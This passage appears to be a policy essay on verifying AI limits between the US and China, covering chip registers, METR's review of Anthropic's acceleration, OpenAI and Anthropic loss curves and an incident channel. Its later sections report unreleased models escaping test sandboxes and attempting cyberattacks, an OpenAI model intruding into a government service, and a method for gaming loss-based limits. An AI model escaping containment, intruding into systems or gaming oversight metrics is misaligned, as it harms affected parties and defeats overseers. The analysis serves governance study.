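A register could also expose things unrelated to the limit. If China declared the serial numbers of Nvidia chips obtained in breach of American export controls, investigators might trace each one to its first buyer and from there to the smugglers. China would then have a reason to leave those chips out even if it did not intend to break the agreement, and every omission would look like preparation for cheating. The negotiators might have to promise not to use the register to prosecute anyone, or allow China to list chips without their serial numbers.

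Declared figures would be useful even if they matched the public ones. China can ignore or dispute an Epoch AI estimate, but it could not easily disown a number it had signed. Like the Soviet database of 1979, a signed declaration would give inspectors something to check against.

Hidden sites would remain the main gap. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could go unnoticed and together hold a significant amount of compute. At Horinger's ratio, a 20-megawatt site would hold nearly 10,000 H100 equivalents, so five would roughly match the 50,000 missing chips in the example of an incomplete register. A few small computing sites are easier to miss than the large network of missile bases that American satellites ruled out in 1961.

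### What intelligence services may know

A government's estimate of another country's AI strength may be much better than anything public. Intelligence agencies can recruit engineers, intercept messages, break into networks and buy commercial data that others cannot afford. Officials also seem to learn of some smuggling long before the public does. The US Commerce Department, for example, had stopped some Supermicro shipments well before prosecutors revealed the case in an indictment.

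The American government may not have a full picture either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that Washington would need to require cloud companies to identify their customers, and expressed only a hope that the government already had a credible secret estimate. Good sources on one lab would not necessarily reveal what another was doing. American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960 and Iraqi weapons in 2002, despite having far more resources than outsiders.

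China's intelligence services presumably have an easier task in one respect, because much of the record of American construction is in English-language permits and company accounts. Their success at spying on the labs themselves is harder to judge. If they stole the weights of an unreleased model, they would learn exactly how capable it was, but neither China nor the lab would have much reason to announce the theft.

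A country loses little by disclosing its position if a rival's spies already know it, but its leaders can rarely be sure what those spies have found. This uncertainty affects how governments bargain over inspections. In 1921 Japan's delegates in Washington tried to conceal the lowest naval ratio they would accept, but American code-breakers already knew it.

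## What OpenAI and Anthropic revealed about their progress in late 2026

AI companies know far more about their unreleased models than outsiders can work out from satellite images and public tests. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed some of what they knew, though no agreement required them to. Anthropic let evaluators from METR study its research from the inside, then removed much of their evidence from the published report. OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, and Anthropic responded with its own.

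### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. Anthropic supported the argument with data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gave current figures for how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The paper offered these as measures the public could follow, and said they would probably change if labs agreed to slow down. Anthropic also planned to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

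METR was already working at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed METR test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for its data analysis.

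The access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders therefore have only the company's own account of this division, which it had just offered as a public measure.

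### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into one score. The leading score on Epoch AI's original index rose from 147 in April 2025 to about 159 in March 2026, or roughly one point a month.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

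The figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Unreleased models affected the result. METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

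An acceleration figure like this is some evidence of how a company stands relative to its rivals. A company improving at 1.9 times its old pace gains almost 11 months a year on a rival still improving at that old pace. At 1.5 times the gain is 6 months, and at 2.8 times it is nearly 22. The figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that rivals were speeding up too, so the real gain was probably smaller.

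METR based its overall judgement on more than test scores. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

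In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but with AI assistance they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

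### A verdict without its evidence

Anthropic had described how much AI was accelerating its research in an August risk report, which had public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

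METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could not know that the estimate was so close to 2.

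METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. However, the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording gave readers little reason to suspect this.

Readers of the November assessment faced a similar problem, because METR could describe its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

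METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they could not learn from the August report.

METR's record also gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence. It objected to the small sample in a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The redactions prevent outsiders from finding mistakes like that in the unpublished evidence.

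METR disclosed its own possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is unclear whether such pressure would raise or lower the estimate. A company calling for a slowdown might welcome evidence of acceleration, and so might one that wants customers to think it is ahead.

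A reader who trusts METR can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The hidden evidence did not make the estimate precise, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about them too. Mowshowitz infers that the redactions hid a stronger case for acceleration, but readers cannot confirm this. They also cannot judge how long the acceleration will last, because that judgment depends largely on the bottlenecks and forecasts that Anthropic redacted.

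### How to read a loss curve

On 22 November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 1.39 if the model gives "chocolate" a 25 per cent chance and 0.69 if it gives 50 per cent. The tester does the same for every token in a long text and averages the results.

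Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.7 to about 2. At a perplexity of 2, the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured the loss on code from its internal codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model of that name, explains that a model is unlikely to have memorised this code during training because the code is not public. This makes the test more reliable, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

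METR staff still concluded from the curve that loss had fallen much faster since February 2026. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased model from November. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one.

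The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. If the true earlier rate were 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would be about fivefold. The new rate is also based on only about nine months of releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of test code is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

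The curve also showed where OpenAI had been making progress. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but its loss was only slightly lower. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again, and the unreleased model was better still. Competitors could see when OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve, but not how OpenAI had improved it.

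### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after OpenAI's. It ran from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 observed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model had much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

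The two curves do not show which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only their shapes are comparable, because each lab measured loss on its own data and in its own units. For example, the same model has a lower loss on more repetitive code because that code is easier to predict.

Loss per token also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. A company that divides the passage into 12 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 16 has a loss of 0.75 and appears to be well ahead.

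Even the slopes are only roughly comparable. If both models improve until the total loss is 9, one company reports a fall of 0.25 and the other a fall of about 0.19. A change in slope is more reliable, because if the total loss starts falling seven times as fast, the reported loss does too, however many tokens the passage contains. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each see whether the other was speeding up without learning the size of the gap between them.

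On the day Kaplan published the curve, McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and that many took far less.

That matters for any agreement based on compute. If countries had to declare only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, they would not have had to declare most of the year's Claude models. Even the lowest estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, is above that level. A Chinese lab with the right methods might therefore need only one known site to train a comparable model. It would still have to discover those methods, and McCandlish's figure does not include the experiments needed to find them.

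### Whether loss should be a limit

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to support a proposal. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a measure based on loss would track general intelligence no matter how much of the research AI was doing. He expects further transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be, so tests for particular abilities could miss them.

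Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Loss has practical advantages for setting such limits because, as Lorica notes, it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The AECI depends on benchmarks, and METR found that models increasingly score close to the maximum on those Anthropic uses.

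Kaplan also values loss as a research tool, because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he raised three objections to using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared the losses on OpenAI's chart with Anthropic's own capability scores, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
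|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher, or about a year of progress at one point a month. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

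These examples come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing and most of its gains came from later training. Loss may be a better guide now that it is falling quickly, and Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements. Still, the examples show that a limit on loss alone could restrict a weaker model while allowing a stronger one.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by changing the training or the test format so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. For example, a developer could reduce every probability the model assigns by a tenth and spread the total removed evenly over all possible tokens. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.1. At the rate METR calculated, that would hide about eight months of progress. An inspector could probably undo the change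 with access to the model's weights, but could not do so from the reported loss alone.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that it is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages the result on a known dataset.

The last objection concerns how labs would respond. If the limit counted only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Labs could also use the pause to develop better training methods, so progress might jump as soon as they lifted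 the limit or one of them broke it.

Kaplan would add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that a pacing agreement would address, especially AI improving itself without human oversight, but they are harder to verify than loss. A computer can calculate loss the same way every time, and cryptographic proofs might eventually confirm the result. METR spent eleven weeks inside one company assessing research acceleration, and estimated a factor somewhere between 1.3 and 3.

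### Who gained from the disclosures

The public got its best evidence so far that progress inside OpenAI and Anthropic was accelerating, and learned that both had better models than they had released. The two measures support each other to some extent, because they come from different companies and test different things. But no outsider has checked either loss curve. Both companies also published their curves while arguing for a slower pace, and signs of rapid progress strengthen that argument.

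Competitors learned more about how far along the two companies were than about their methods. They learned from METR's report that Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute, so they could look for the cause in AI assistance, hiring or better algorithms. Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have helped them choose between these explanations. OpenAI's curve showed competitors how far along it was, but not how it trained its models. Both companies seem to have worried more about protecting trade secrets than about rivals knowing their pace, though each published only what it chose to.

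The curves could be a starting point for a pacing agreement, but they do not yet provide a common scale. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for different tokens would be easy. Agreeing on the test text would be harder, because it has to be unpublished so that models cannot memorise it, and neither company would want to send the other its private code. A third party could write new code, run the test and report only whether a model had crossed a limit. But Pachocki envisages successive limits, and whenever a company asked to pass one, the others would learn that it had reached that limit, just as they would if it declared a run above a compute threshold.

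The order of events also suggests that companies share more readily when others do. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that Anthropic's loss figures were among the evidence hidden in METR's report, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld its figures on 5 November and published at least some of them on 4 December, after OpenAI had released its own. An agreement could make sharing easier by having all the labs hand over their figures at the same time, so that none had to go first.

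## American and Chinese bargaining over AI limits in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish figures about their own progress, but the American and Chinese governments have not promised each other anything comparable. By early December 2026 they had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, hold regular talks about AI, and keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit AI development, and none of the terms they announced included verification or data exchange.

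### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, their delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models.

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was describing a communication channel, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, although China had long wanted to revisit them. China's commerce ministry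 later said that the countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

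On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported a week later that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange either.

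Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring at one point to any military decision and at another only to major operations.

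Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the new promise will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It governs how armed forces use AI and does not restrict how capable AI may become. It would be hard to verify because an inspector would have to examine the software and procedures a military uses to give orders.

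The transparency Bessent described therefore covers incidents and perhaps testing methods. Neither government has to tell the other how many chips it has, what it is training or how well its unreleased models perform.

### Who would gain from disclosure

Bessent said in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he was right, American influence in the talks depends on how large China believes the lead is. Records showing that China was only three months behind would weaken the American position, while records showing a wider gap would strengthen it. But if the records of a wider gap were detailed enough to be convincing, they might also show Chinese labs how to catch up.

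China has reasons to hide both weakness and strength. If it disclosed that it was weaker than the Americans thought, they could hold out for better terms. If it disclosed that it was stronger, they might tighten export controls again.

The country that is behind in AI can sometimes gain by showing how far behind it is. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not pause AI development without losing its edge to China. Evidence that China was further behind than Johnson feared would weaken this argument. The United States might then slow down, which would give China more time to catch up.

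In public, each country tends to emphasise the comparison that suits it. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said the Americans were anxious because China was closing the gap. Both could be right, since China is much further behind in chips than in released models. A shared chip register would tend to support Bessent's account, while shared tests of models might support the Chinese one.

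### A deal that leaves China second

Slowing both countries equally would preserve the American lead. If China is three months behind and both countries halve their speed, China will need six months to reach the present American level, and by then the United States will be just as far ahead in capability. If both stop completely, China will stay behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will reject a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, and to forgo it in exchange for an agreement under which both countries slow down.

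An illustrative calculation shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China values finishing first at 1, finishing second at 0.25 and a catastrophe at 0. A race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a deal removes that risk. China believes it has a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the United States in an open race, but only a 10 per cent chance if the United States throttles it. The value of an open race to China is then 0.8 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25), or 0.44. The other values follow in the same way:

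| Outcome | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Open race | 0.44 |
| Race while throttled | 0.26 |
| Deal that leaves China a 20% chance of overtaking | 0.40 |
| Deal that fixes China in second place | 0.25 |

Without the threat, China prefers an open race to either deal. The threat leads China to accept the deal that leaves it a chance of overtaking the United States, but it still narrowly rejects the one that would keep it permanently in second place.

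Information about who is ahead could have the same effect as the threat. If shared data convinced China that its chance in an open race was 30 per cent rather than 40, the race would be worth only 0.38 to China, and it would accept the more generous deal. If the data showed that China was closer than it had believed, a deal would be harder to reach.

One objection to Goldstein and Salib's proposal is that China may not be vulnerable enough to the threat. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to develop its own. The United States could still apply pressure in other ways, such as by restricting chipmaking equipment or the rental of chips abroad. Another objection is that China could retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

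A threat also works only if a deal would remove it. The United States announced tighter limits on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, after keeping export controls out of the September talks. If China expects to face the restrictions whatever it does, they give it no reason to slow down. Offering to lift them in return for a deal would give it a reason, but if the deal later collapsed, China would keep any chips it had bought.

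Pressure could also confirm Chinese suspicions about the purpose of a slowdown. When Dario Amodei called for one in September, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The experts in Qi's article went further, saying that both the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who did not were trying to contain China. China would also have more reason to hide chips if it were under threat, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

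### Equal caps, ratios and freezes

An agreement's limits determine both who stays ahead and how much each side has to disclose. Suppose the United States has computing power equal to 15 million H100 chips and China has the equivalent of 2 million, which is close to outside estimates for the end of 2025. If both totals grow 2.5-fold a year until they reach a limit, three possible agreements would have these effects:

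| Limit | When the United States stops growing | When China stops growing | Final ratio | What the limit itself requires them to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 20 million each | After 4 months | After 30 months | 1 to 1 | Whether each is below 20 million |
| Proportional caps of 20 million and 8 million | After 4 months | After 18 months | 2.5 to 1 | Whether each is below its own cap |
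| Freeze at current levels | Now | Now | 7.5 to 1 | Both totals |

An equal cap favours China because the United States has to stop first and wait for China to catch up. The two sides could agree on the cap without declaring their current totals, and inspectors would only have to confirm that neither had exceeded it. But a country that stopped buying chips would reveal that it had probably reached the cap. An equal cap of 2 million H100 equivalents would require more disclosure, since the United States would have to give up 13 million and prove it.

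Proportional caps make the ranking part of the agreement, as the Washington naval treaty did. Inspectors could again check the caps without reporting exact totals. The negotiations would reveal more, because neither government can judge whether a ratio of 2.5 to 1 is a good offer without some idea of the current ratio. China's willingness to accept the lower cap would also suggest how well it expected to do without a deal.

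A freeze requires the most accurate starting figures. Outside estimates of China's stock at the end of 2025 ranged from 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. If the agreement used the low figure and the high one was correct, China would have to give up almost half its chips. If it used the high figure and the low one was correct, China could nearly double its stock during the supposed freeze. China would therefore have to declare a total and let inspectors confirm it. Each side would also be tempted to declare chips it did not have, so that it could add them later.

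The United States could also try to fix a ratio without China's agreement. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of the chips America exports to the performance of chips made in China, to maintain a fixed American advantage. This would not require Chinese inspectors in America, but American officials would need good estimates of Chinese production and would also have to limit the number of chips exported. According to the article, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. An H200 has about the same maximum speed as an H100, so an order of that size would roughly double China's stock.

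Limits on individual training runs avoid stating a ratio. If neither country may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, a country with 7.5 times as many chips can still carry out about 7.5 times as many runs and experiments. China could present such an agreement as equal treatment, while the United States would keep much of its advantage. The naval powers did something similar in 1936, when they limited the size of each ship but not of each fleet.

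### Openness about intentions

China has long argued that countries with small nuclear arsenals should be open about their intentions but need not publish how many weapons they have. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has urged the other nuclear powers to do the same. Chinese officials say that a clear policy reassures other countries more than a list of warheads, which could help an attacker. Critics reply that nobody can verify such a promise by inspection, and that a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build missiles.

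Chinese statements about AI in 2026 similarly described aims and principles. In Washington, Xi said that AI development should always remain under human control. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and said that AI should promote common prosperity and security (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Neither man mentioned declaring chips or training runs, and American officials were not offering figures either. Xi and Wang did not, however, draw a parallel with nuclear weapons.

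The nuclear argument fits AI only partly. Hiding a data centre could protect it from sabotage, but China does not need its chips to survive an attack to deter one, as it does its missiles. Chinese companies have also been more open than American ones about what their models can do, because they let anyone download many of their best models. This openness is a commercial choice, and China could end it without breaking any agreement.

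Some people in China also doubt that arms control served the weaker superpower well. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This was one remark by an unnamed person, and arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse. But the remark suggests that American negotiators who cite the Cold War treaties as a model may remind Chinese officials that the Soviet Union lost.

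### A joint paper on verification

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other American, British and Chinese researchers. It examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping AI safety commitments.

After drawing lessons from past cooperation, they examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, the goal of keeping AI under human control is too vague to verify. A country could more easily prove that a lab had run an agreed test before releasing a model, and could do so without revealing the score.

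Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These correspond roughly to human inspectors and auditors, cryptographic proofs, and monitoring equipment in data centres. Human inspection could start soonest but would probably reveal the most.

Shih and colleagues write that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take more research and testing, along with discussions with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust.

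Joint development would be a less sensitive first step than inspections. Engineers from both countries could test a network tap or a cryptographic proof on an open-weight model and look for ways to cheat or extract hidden data. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or how many chips it has. This would fit Daley's advice to find out what the instruments leak before governments commit themselves. The engineers would still learn something about each other's skill in attacking such equipment, so each government might hold back its best methods.

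### What a warning gives away

An agreement to send warnings requires much less disclosure than a cap. Under a cap, a country has to provide regular evidence that it is complying, even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the incident channel, a country has to report only serious incidents, and the other government has no right to check.

A warning can still reveal progress, as Ding's model of safety announcements shows. Goldstein and Salib mention recent incidents in which unreleased models escaped the isolated systems where American companies were testing them and attempted cyberattacks. If the United States had warned China of such an escape, China would have learned that an American company had a model able to do this.

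The sender could leave out most of what a competitor would want. To protect its networks, the receiving government needs to know how the attack works, which systems are at risk and whether the escaped model is still running, but not how much compute went into the model or how it scored on other tests. The Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details. Sharing testing methods would also reveal less than sharing results, though a competitor might infer from a new test for a particular kind of attack that a lab had seen a model attempt one.

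The two governments have not yet decided how serious an incident must be to require a warning. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. It is unclear from the public terms whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would require a warning.

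A vague threshold lets each government protect its secrets by deciding that an incident does not qualify. But Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack. A precise threshold would reduce that danger, but each warning would then confirm that a model had reached a known level of ability.

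Neither country can tell from the other's silence whether anything has happened. If an American model broke into a Chinese network and the United States said nothing, China might discover the intrusion and trace it to an American company, or it might never find out. Under a cap, inspectors would be looking for violations all the time, so each country would have to let them see much more.
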